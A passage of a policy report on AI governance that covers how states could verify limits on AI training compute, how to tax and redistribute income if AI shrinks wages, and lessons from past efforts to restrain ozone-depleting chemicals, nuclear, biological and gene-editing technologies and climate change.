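| Records from chips and nearby devices | What the chips are computing | Within days | Partly available; a full system is years away |
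| Inspectors | Whether chips and work match what a state declared | At each visit | Could start within months |
| Whistle-blowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Unpredictable | Available now |
| Intelligence agencies | Any kind of breach | Unpredictable | Available now |
| Evaluators inside companies | Unreleased models and broken promises | Within days or weeks | Beginning |

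Sales records are useful because few companies make advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory those processors need. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s in one place, they could in principle perform 10²⁶ operations in three days, but they are probably scattered among many owners.

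Satellites can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that a state determined to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed. Smaller sites are much harder to tell from ordinary buildings. A training run of 10²⁶ operations over 290 days needs 10,000 chips, so satellites could probably find the site today. If algorithms become six times as efficient within a year, a developer could then get the same result with 1,700 chips, which satellites would probably miss.

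Tracking new chips from the factory is more durable because it doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. Once every new chip is on a register, inspectors only have to search for chips sold before it began. Governments therefore have a good reason to start a register now, before they agree on any limit.

### Seeing what the chips do

Inspectors who know where a chip is still don't know whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describe a way to find out without reading everything the chip processes:

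1. The chip, or a device on the network cables, calculates a short code from the data passing through. The code doesn't reveal the data, but different data would give a different code.
2. The developer later sends the actual programs and data to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there check the material against the codes, run the agreed tests and report only whether the developer kept the rules.

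Some leading chips already have security features that could produce such codes. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design and install separate devices in as little as several months of focused work. Adding new features to the chips themselves would take years, because manufacturers would have to make enough new chips to replace the old ones. A rival would also have trouble confirming that a finished chip contained no hidden functions.

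In 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also think a full system is possible, but expect that states could get around its technical parts until researchers make substantial progress. Over five years, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by a factor of almost 8,000 at Ho and colleagues' rate.

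Such records also cover only the chips that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that such records can't rule out work on better algorithms in small, secret data centres, so thresholds could keep going out of date even under a treaty that banned this research.

Rules on weapons are even harder to check. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work, partly because no army wants a rival to examine its weapons. Bessent says the leaders of the United States and China agreed in Shenzhen to keep people involved in military decisions. With such limited verification, neither country could easily confirm that the other was doing so.

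### People who would know

Before engineers finish any of these devices, inspectors could count chips, interview staff and compare a data centre's records with what its owner declared. Nuclear inspectors do similar work, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of their methods would suit AI.

Whistle-blowers are most useful against large projects. Suppose each person on a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it is 87% with 200 people but only 18% with 20. As AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, so this safeguard will weaken. Its strength also depends on how loyal the staff are, as Baker and colleagues note, and on what happens to those who speak up.

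Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission. But an agency often can't publish its evidence without exposing its source, so other countries have to decide whether to believe it.

The first step of Amodei's plan from September is to place evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they will admit them. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished products. They could also see unreleased models, which matters because hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Kaplan wants them to confirm the measurements that companies publish.

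Amodei compares evaluators invited in by AI companies to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But finding a problem doesn't ensure that it gets fixed in time. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had identified weaknesses at the bank but hadn't made it fix them quickly enough. Evaluators whom a company invites have even less power, since they can't fine it or order it to stop. California's SB 53 lets public bodies check companies' claims about risk, but Ziosi and her co-authors say the state needs more capacity to evaluate AI.

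### Catching a cheat in time

A check is useful only if it reveals cheating before the cheater gains a decisive lead. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. They work out how often they must inspect by estimating a state's "break-out time", roughly how long it would need to build a bomb.

Suppose two states have banned training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, and one of them secretly starts such a run on 10,000 H100s.

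| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The cheat starts the run |
| 60 | Satellite images and power data don't match its declarations |
| 90 | The other state asks to inspect the site |
| 120 | The cheat refuses, which the agreement treats as a breach |
| 180 | The other state imposes penalties and drops its own limits |
| 290 | The run finishes |

The other state responds 110 days before the run finishes. It doesn't have to spend time proving what the chips were doing, because the agreement treats refusing an inspection as a breach.

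A year later, with algorithms six times more efficient, the same chips would produce an equally capable model in about 48 days, so the run would end before anyone noticed a mismatch on day 60. The states would need continuous records from the chips, or a chip register that alerted them before the run began. They would have more time if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a slightly better model doesn't let one country dominate another, because a cheating country would need a much longer lead to do so.

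Checks don't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, each side gets 3 from a mutual pause. A side that cheats gets 4 if the other side doesn't notice in time, and 2 if the other side notices and starts racing too. If *q* is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 4 − 2*q* on average, which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds 0.5. Three independent methods that each have a 30% chance of detecting cheating in time would together have a 66% chance. A project secret enough to get past one method might get past the others too, so the real chance would be lower.

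### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

A state that lets inspectors in may reveal information that its rivals could use against it. If its military relies on AI chips, for example, an enemy could use a list of their locations to choose targets. Harack and colleagues cite Saddam Hussein, who obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared foreign powers would use what the inspectors learned to attack his regime. Companies have similar worries about their algorithms and customers' data.

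The conflict is less severe when inspectors learn only whether the other side is keeping the rules. The neutral data centre is meant to do this. Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that such tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Governments can also take simpler precautions, such as keeping AI chips away from advanced weapons so that an inspector who visits one doesn't see the other.

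Some states might accept inspections only if they took place weeks after the work, when the information was less sensitive. The delay would leave less time to respond. In the timeline above, a 60-day delay would use up more than half of the 110 days.

A system that monitors every large data centre could give whoever runs it a great deal of power, especially if it can also switch chips off. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action, so that no government alone could shut down a rival's data centres.

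## Institutions that could support people if work no longer pays

If AI raises output while wages fall, a country has more to share. Suppose its output doubles from 100 to 200 while labour's share of income falls from 50% to 20%. Total wages drop from 50 to 40, and capital income rises from 50 to 160. A 6.25% tax on capital income would raise 10, enough to replace the lost wages. Keeping workers at half of all income would require raising 60, or 37.5% of capital income. Capital owners would still have 100 left, twice what they had before.

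The levy would come on top of existing taxes, and a high one might discourage some of the investment that doubled output. But many countries already tax high salaries at more than 37.5%, so the main obstacle is making the owners pay, not a lack of money. Owners can fund politicians who oppose the levy or move their profits to another country.

### Taxes that still work when wages shrink

Governments now raise much of their money by taxing wages. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) calculates the most that a tax on wages could raise. If labour's share of output is *s*, and *ε* measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls, the limit is *s*/(1 + *εs*) of output, at a tax rate of 1/(1 + *εs*). With *s* at 20% and *ε* at 0.5, a government could collect 18% of output, but only by taking 91% of every wage. American governments now collect about 25%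 of output from all taxes.

Korinek and Lockwood would therefore rely more on consumption taxes, which reach people who live off capital but don't discourage them from saving. Suppose an investor can spend $100 now or $105 next year. With a 25% consumption tax, she can buy $80 worth of goods now or $84 worth next year, so waiting still gets her 5% more. A 40% tax on investment income would cut that gain to 3%.

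*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that consumption taxes take a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they have. Equal payments to everyone can reverse this. If one household spends $20,000 a year and another spends $200,000, a 25% tax collects $5,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second. Splitting the $55,000 equally gives each household $27,500, which leaves the first $22,500 better off after the tax.

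A consumption tax doesn't collect anything from money that owners never spend. If a few people owned most AI and put nearly all their profits into more AI, Korinek and Lockwood would tax the AI capital itself. They treat this as a harvesting problem, since taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%, while a variant with other standard assumptions gives 11%. Both results depend on the government still being able to collect the tax, which might not be possible if people had lost control of AI.

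*Position* (2026) argues for taxing the tokens that models process. Korinek and Lockwood support such a tax if only final consumers pay it, as with a sales tax. However, a developer could halve its tax bill by splitting text into tokens twice as long. A tax on chips or robots would discourage investment. Korinek and Lockwood consider that a drawback while people remain the main consumers, but supporters of pacing AI development might welcome it. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs.

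### What people do with a basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by Sam Altman, tested something similar by giving 1,000 low-income adults in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. According to the University of Toronto Department of Economics, $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments came from OpenAI, which would benefit if cash made people more willing to accept automation.

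The recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group. Their other income was also roughly $1,500 to $2,000 a year lower, depending on the version of the study, but this was far less than the extra $11,400 they received. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, who ran the study, call the effect on work "moderate". They found that recipients spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure, with no improvement in the quality of their jobs and no significant increase in education or training. The 19th (2024) reports that single parents were about four percentage points more likely to have left their jobs, perhaps to look after their children. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these improvements had faded by the second, according to OpenResearch's report, as quoted by Futurism.

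If machines did most jobs, it would matter little that people worked slightly less. The fading benefits are more worrying, because they suggest that $1,000 a month doesn't solve people's problems even when most of them can also work. The trial can't show what happens when everyone receives money permanently. Alaska provides better evidence of this, since it has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the dividend didn't reduce overall employment, though it increased part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. But the dividend is usually only $1,000 to $2,000 a year, too little to live on.

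Paying $1,000 a month to roughly 270 million American adults would cost $3.2 trillion a year, about a tenth of national output. The 6.25% levy in the example at the start of this section raises 10, which is also a tenth of the original output. But $12,000 a year is about a fifth of a typical full-time salary, so people who lost their jobs would still be much poorer.

### Owning a share of the machines

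A public wealth fund can give citizens a share of capital income without an annual tax on that income. Norway invests its oil revenue abroad and aims to spend only the fund's expected return, about 3% a year. The fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, so this comes to over $9,000 a person each year, which the government spends on public services. Alaska pays residents a dividend directly, which makes the benefit more visible but not much safer. In 2016 the governor halved the dividend to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

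In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would give such a fund half ownership of the largest American AI companies through a one-time 50% tax paid in stock (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026). *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (McNeal, 2026) reports an estimate that the fund would hold $7 trillion and pay everyone in the country about $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. At that rate, the fund would have to be twelve times as large to pay $1,000 a month.

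President Trump also likes the idea of public stakes. He told reporters that month that such stakes would make Americans partners "in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*), that stake would be worth about $125 per American, and a 5% dividend would pay each person about $6 a year.

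Public ownership can also make regulation harder. If a six-week pause lowered AI share prices by 1%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $70 billion, and voters expecting dividends might oppose the pause. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suspects that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder partly as insurance against regulation. Sanders' bill tries to prevent this by letting an independent commission block company decisions that would harm the public.

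AI developers could also commit in advance to sharing extraordinarily large profits. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed a binding agreement to give part of them away. If the clause took half of a company's profits above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, a company with $2.2 trillion in profits would owe $500 billion, roughly $60 for every person on Earth. Signing has a low expected cost while such profits seem unlikely, because a company that never makes them owes nothing.

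A windfall clause, in which a company promises to share extremely large profits, becomes expensive to keep once those profits arrive. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and reserved anything beyond that for its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, leaving the nonprofit with a stake of about 26%. People outside the company would therefore need to be able to enforce a windfall clause in court.

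### Keeping people in paid work

Many people want a job for more than the money, and shorter hours could spread the remaining work among more of them. In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies tried a shorter week without cutting pay, and 56 chose to continue after the trial ended. But these companies had volunteered, probably because they expected a shorter week to work. If employers pay the same for four days as they did for five, each day of work costs them 25% more, which gives them another reason to automate unless people get as much done in four days.

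A government could instead guarantee a job to anyone who wants one. The Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl did this in 2020 for its long-term unemployed residents. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes, more social contact and more structured days. A job guarantee could become very expensive if most workers needed it, and officials would have to invent useful tasks that machines couldn't do better. Korinek and Lockwood cite earlier research that found that tying payments to work makes sense only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social ties or political stability.

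Slowing automation would give people more time to adjust. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, which would slow automation by charging each firm for the customers other firms lose when it automates. Taxes can also encourage companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them, but Korinek and Lockwood note that this stops working once human labour has lost most of its value. These measures are therefore most useful early on.

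### Why countries undercut one another's taxes

A tax on capital income can fail because profits move between countries more easily than people do. Suppose countries A and B each have 160 in capital income and can tax it at either 37.5% or 25%. If their rates differ, three-quarters of the capital income in the higher-tax country moves to the other. The table shows their revenue, with A's first.

| | B taxes at 37.5% | B taxes at 25% |
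|---|---|---|
| A taxes at 37.5% | 60, 60 | 15, 70 |
| A taxes at 25% | 70, 15 | 40, 40 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries cut their rates and lose a third of their revenue. Consumption taxes avoid much of the problem, because people mostly pay them where they live.

Governments designed a global minimum tax to remove the reward for undercutting other countries' tax rates. According to BDO's *Pillar Two*, company groups with revenue above €750 million should pay at least 15% in each country where they operate. If a group earns €1 billion in a country that taxes it at 5%, it pays €50 million there and owes a top-up of about €100 million. The low-tax country can collect the top-up. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can. A country that keeps its rate at 5% and doesn't collect the top-up therefore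 gives up money without saving the company anything.

In January 2026 the 147 countries in the OECD-led talks weakened this arrangement. The new deal effectively exempts American multinationals from most of the rules because the United States has its own minimum taxes, according to EY's *Global Tax Policy and Controversy Watch* (2026). Low-tax countries can still collect top-ups from American companies, but if they don't, other countries mostly can't collect the tax instead. This is a serious gap for AI, since most leading developers outside China are American. Even without the exemption, a 15% minimum rate is well below the 37.5% needed to keep workers at half of all income.

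### Countries with workers but no AI companies

Call centres and similar services employ nearly two million people in the Philippines, mostly for foreign clients. If an American company's AI took over that work, Filipino workers would lose their wages and the profits would go to California. A tax on AI services wouldn't help the Philippines much, because most of the customers are abroad too. Sanders' fund would pay people in the United States, and a basic income financed by American taxes probably would too.

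Countries whose own residents buy AI services can tax those sales, but they risk retaliation. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. A country can also buy shares in foreign AI companies, as Norway's sovereign wealth fund does, so that its investments gain when AI reduces its workers' income. That is good insurance for a country with savings, but the countries most exposed to losing low-wage office work often have large debts. They would depend on a global windfall clause or on aid, and no state has a strong selfish reason to provide either.

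### What became law in 2026

Politicians, unions, economists and AI companies all made proposals in 2026, but few became law.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replace much of the tax on wages with consumption taxes as wages shrink | Korinek and Lockwood, January | Proposal only |
| Public wealth fund, four-day week, higher taxes on capital | OpenAI, April | Proposal only |
| Study severance pay, employment insurance and giving people capital | California's governor, May | Order in force |
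| Make employers report AI's effect on jobs | New York's legislature, June | Passed; still unsigned on July 22 |
| Put half of the largest AI companies in a public fund | Sanders, June | Not passed |
| Increase aid as unemployment rises | Anthropic, June | Proposal only |
| One-time 5% tax on California's billionaires | A health workers' union | Voters rejected it in November |

The California Governor's Office (2026) announced an order that directs state agencies to explore policies but doesn't pay anyone. A New York bill would create the first rule of its kind in the country, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026), but it concerns information, not income. A 2025 federal law comes closest to spreading ownership. It puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a 5% annual return above inflation,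 that would grow to about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday.

AI companies have proposed much more. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI wants every American citizen to have a stake in AI's growth, though Tech Policy Press calls the mechanisms for its fund vague. Anthropic proposes training grants and wage insurance if unemployment reaches around 5%, and expanded unemployment benefits if it reaches around 10%. It reserves new taxes and a possible basic income for unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic has also committed $350 million to research and fellowships, about $1 per American. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) reports that in June Dario Amodei called for a tax on "relevant companies" or on capital gains to fund a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

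The California vote shows how hard it is to tax large fortunes even while most voters still have jobs. The union expected its tax to raise about $100 billion, mostly for health care. Opponents said billionaires would leave, and the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* puts the net loss from departures at $25 billion. According to The Washington Times (2026), the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman replied that the tax would cover 25 years of lost revenue even if every billionaire left. The main opposition committee raised more than $333 million, including over $100 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, and 52.9% of voters rejected the tax, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026). Voters may have rejected this tax rather than redistribution in general, and the union plans to try again in 2028, LAist reports.

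### Acting while workers still have leverage

Workers can more easily demand a share of the gains while employers still need them. A weakness of Anthropic's plan is that it delays the largest transfers until unemployment is so high that workers would have little power to insist on them.

Acting early is also cheaper. A 5% stake in a $1 trillion company would cost a government $50 billion, but $500 billion if the company grew tenfold first. Korinek and Lockwood describe public shareholdings as insurance because they pay little if AI stalls and a lot if it transforms the economy. Investors would also have less reason to complain of confiscation if they knew the terms before they made their fortunes.

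The Industrial Revolution shows that wages can lag behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Wages began to catch up only after that. Other historians find somewhat faster wage growth, but institutions to support workers still developed slowly. Parliament banned trade unions in 1799 and legalised them in 1824. Most working men in towns got the vote in 1867, old-age pensions began in 1909 and unemployment insurance followed in 1911.

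Wages had recovered long before most of these reforms. Between 1840 and 1900 they rose by 123%, while output per worker rose by 90%. Allen argues that wages rose because Britain had built up enough capital to equip its workers, which made them more productive. Investment in AI might replace workers instead of equipping them, so this recovery may not be repeated.

Modern governments can get money to people quickly. In 2020 the United States began sending payments of up to $1,200 to most adults within about a month of declaring the pandemic an emergency. But the payments were temporary, the government borrowed the money, and almost everyone expected to go back to work. A permanent income for people whom employers no longer need would require owners of capital to pay for it every year.

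A country can prepare for this without knowing how AI will turn out. It could now pass a levy on capital income that starts at zero and rises automatically as labour's share of national income falls. People who expect jobs to last would have little reason to object, since they would expect the levy to stay near zero. A later government could repeal it, as Alaska's governor cut the state's dividend, but it would have to do so openly and against the wishes of the people already receiving the money.

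## What past attempts to restrain dangerous technologies show

Governments have nearly eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and most countries have not built nuclear weapons. Governments failed badly with biological weapons, which the Soviet Union mass-produced in secret after promising to give them up. In most of the successes, countries sacrificed little by giving up the technology, which will probably not be true of AI.

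### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. They had a theory but no measurements of damage. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the two chemists told reporters a 10% loss of ozone could cause up to 80,000 more skin cancers a year in the United States, and that they called for a ban on CFC sprays.

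The industry attacked the theory and the chemists. In 1975, the chairman of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense", according to *Du Pont*, a paper by the campaign group Greenpeace. Two years later, the president of an aerosol company suggested that the KGB was orchestrating criticism of CFCs, the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reports. Many scientists were also wary. Almost no university chemistry department invited Rowland to speak for nearly a decade, according to the New Statesman (2012), and James Lovelock, the first to measure CFCs in the air, called for a "bit of British caution".

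DuPont also made arguments whose merit didn't depend on who made them. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that the company asked for two or three years of research before any rules on CFCs, and warned that the chemicals supported 200,000 American jobs. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

American consumers acted against CFC sprays before their government did. Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would give them up, and almost every American company had switched to cheaper alternatives by the time the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. But most of Europe kept using them, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. Concern faded in the early 1980s, and DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. New scientific reports had lowered the predicted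 ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%, so people in 1983 could reasonably have concluded that Rowland had exaggerated the danger.

In May 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this "ozone hole". Governments negotiated a treaty while researchers were still arguing about the cause, and signed it a few weeks before strong evidence against CFCs arrived.

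By then DuPont had changed sides. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the reason was largely money. CFCs had become barely profitable, and the company feared strict American rules that wouldn't bind its foreign rivals. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few competitors could make them. Customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were legal, so DuPont needed a worldwide limit to create the market. The higher price cost customers little. If a refrigerator contained a kilogram of CFCs at $1.50, a substitute at ten times the price would have added $13.50 to its cost.

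The danger to the ozone layer was real, but chemical companies also hoped to profit from selling CFC substitutes. Some sceptics claimed that the companies had invented the danger to sell the substitutes, much as critics now accuse AI companies of using fear to win favourable rules.

In September 1987, at talks organised by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. It required members to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It would take effect once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it. Under the original trade rules, in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had a year after the treaty took effect to ban imports of the chemicals from countries outside it, with bans on products containing them to follow. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs completely and created a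 fund to cover poorer countries' extra costs.

The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to Andersen and colleagues, and every country had ratified it by 2009. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) cites a 2022 assessment projecting that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. The American agency NOAA (2026) reports that unusual weather made this year's hole the seventh-largest in 48 years, though it would have been larger without the treaty.

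*Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion* gives a US government estimate that the Montreal Protocol will prevent 443 million skin cancers and 2.3 million deaths from them among people in the United States born between 1890 and 2100. *The effects of exposure to solar radiation on human health* points out that this estimate assumes people would have kept sunbathing as before without the treaty, so it may be too high.

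### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Ten countries voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

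The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the other to go first. Baruch's plan would have opened Soviet territory to inspectors while the United States still had its atomic bombs. The Soviet plan would have made the United States disarm before it could check for Soviet cheating. The United States and China could have the same dispute over AI, with whichever country is ahead asking for inspections before it gives up its lead.

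After Hiroshima, nobody could doubt the bomb's power, but officials dismissed warnings of an arms race. President Truman called Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the bomb's design, a "cry-baby scientist". Many scientists expected the Soviet Union to catch up within about five years, while General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought it might take twenty.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, with a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, while the other members promised never to get any. In return, those members could have nuclear power under inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). President Kennedy had feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and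 tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining.

Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave up little by joining, because an American or Soviet alliance already protected them. Others could be fairly sure that their neighbours weren't building nuclear weapons either, as in an assurance game. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, partly because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. Governments gave inspectors wider powers only afterwards. The treaty also didn't stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons. The world's stock of warheads grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000, and it is now about 12,000.

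*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes START, the 1991 arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, as perhaps the closest model for an agreement on AI. The treaty was set to expire after 15 years unless renewed, and either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. Such a clause makes signing less risky. But a country might be able to train a new frontier model within six months, whereas rebuilding a nuclear arsenal would have taken much longer.

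### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and three years later it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in opening the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. The treaty bans countries from developing, making or storing such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

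Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union set up a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. The secret weapons programme came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

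The American government voiced suspicions of a leak at Sverdlovsk in 1980, but some Western scientists doubted them, including the biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against America's own germ weapons. In 1981 the same government accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying a poisonous "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, and Meselson and others found that the yellow spots were almost certainly bee droppings. In 1992 Meselson led a team to Sverdlovsk that found evidence confirming the leak. Without inspections, outsiders had had no good way to tell which accusation was true.

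By July 2023, inspectors under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. But inspections did not stop Syria, which joined in 2013, from using chemical weapons afterwards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still treats this treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as the strongest precedents for AI, because both combine legal duties with technical checks.

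### Editing the genes of future children

In 2015, after the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it much easier to alter embryos, leading biologists urged their colleagues not to create children with edited genes. An international summit that December said it would be irresponsible to proceed until researchers resolved the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The summit's statement amounted to a voluntary moratorium, with no inspectors or penalties of its own. Some people thought the concern was excessive. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that year that bioethicists should "get out of the way" of research that could save lives.

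In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. He and his colleagues had also produced a third child from an edited embryo. Nobody is publicly known to have done so since. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that no country explicitly allowed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Of the 96 countries with relevant policies, 75 prohibited it, though five of those made exceptions.

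This restraint has required little sacrifice, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead, and a country that edited its children's genes would wait decades for any advantage. American start-ups began raising money in 2025 to research embryo editing, which may mean the norm is weakening. The He case is also a poor model for dealing with a dangerous AI. China punished him after the babies were born, which may deter others, but punishing someone after people have permanently lost control of AI would be too late.

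### Climate change

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, when it was far from meeting its target, and faced no penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and reports its progress, but nobody can punish it for falling short. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

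Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were about two-thirds higher in 2025 than in 1990, but the outlook has improved. UNEP estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming this century, down from the 3 °C to 3.5 °C it expected when countries adopted the Paris Agreement. Much of the improvement is probably due to solar power, whose cost has fallen by about 90% since 2010, after governments subsidised it and Chinese factories learned to make panels cheaply.

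Critics called climate scientists alarmists, as they had Rowland, but the opposition to climate science has lasted for decades. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate negotiators would have a harder time than ozone negotiators had, because the costs of cutting emissions would fall heavily on a few industries while the benefits would be spread thinly. Unlike DuPont, which could make the substitute for its own product, coal companies can't make coal without carbon.

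### Where AI stands

The table compares the five cases with AI. The entries are judgements, and some cases changed a good deal over the years.

| | Ozone | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Gene editing | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors that matter | A few large producers | A few states at first, then dozens | Any state with good laboratories | Any skilled clinic | All large economies | A few companies and two main states |
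| Visibility | High | Fairly high | Low | Low until a birth | High | High for large data centres, low for research |
| Cost of holding back | Low | High without a strong ally | Low for nuclear powers | Low | High | Potentially very high |
| Substitute | Yes, once rules created a market | An ally's protection | Other weapons | Embryo screening | Increasingly | Narrower AI, in part |
| Harm to the violator | A small share | If others retaliate | From accidents | Little | A small share | Severe from loss of control, little from others' lost wages |
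| Disaster already seen | Ozone hole | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Mainly in wartime China | No | In part | Small incidents |
| Result so far | 99% phased out | Nine nuclear states | Huge secret programme | One known offender | Emissions up by two-thirds since 1990 | Undecided |

AI is most like nuclear weapons in that only a few actors matter and others can easily find their largest sites. Both make restraint easier, but these advantages will shrink if better algorithms let more developers train dangerous models on fewer chips.

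The economic cost of holding back is a much bigger obstacle. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that countries can't restrict military AI without also restricting the AI that makes their economies more productive. Nuclear inspectors can separate civilian from military uses more easily, because most power stations run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, a bomb usually needs about 90%, and instruments can measure the difference. The same AI model can find flaws in a bank's software for engineers to fix or for attackers to exploit. Pacing AI development would cost less than banning it, but still far more than switching to substitutes for CFCs did.

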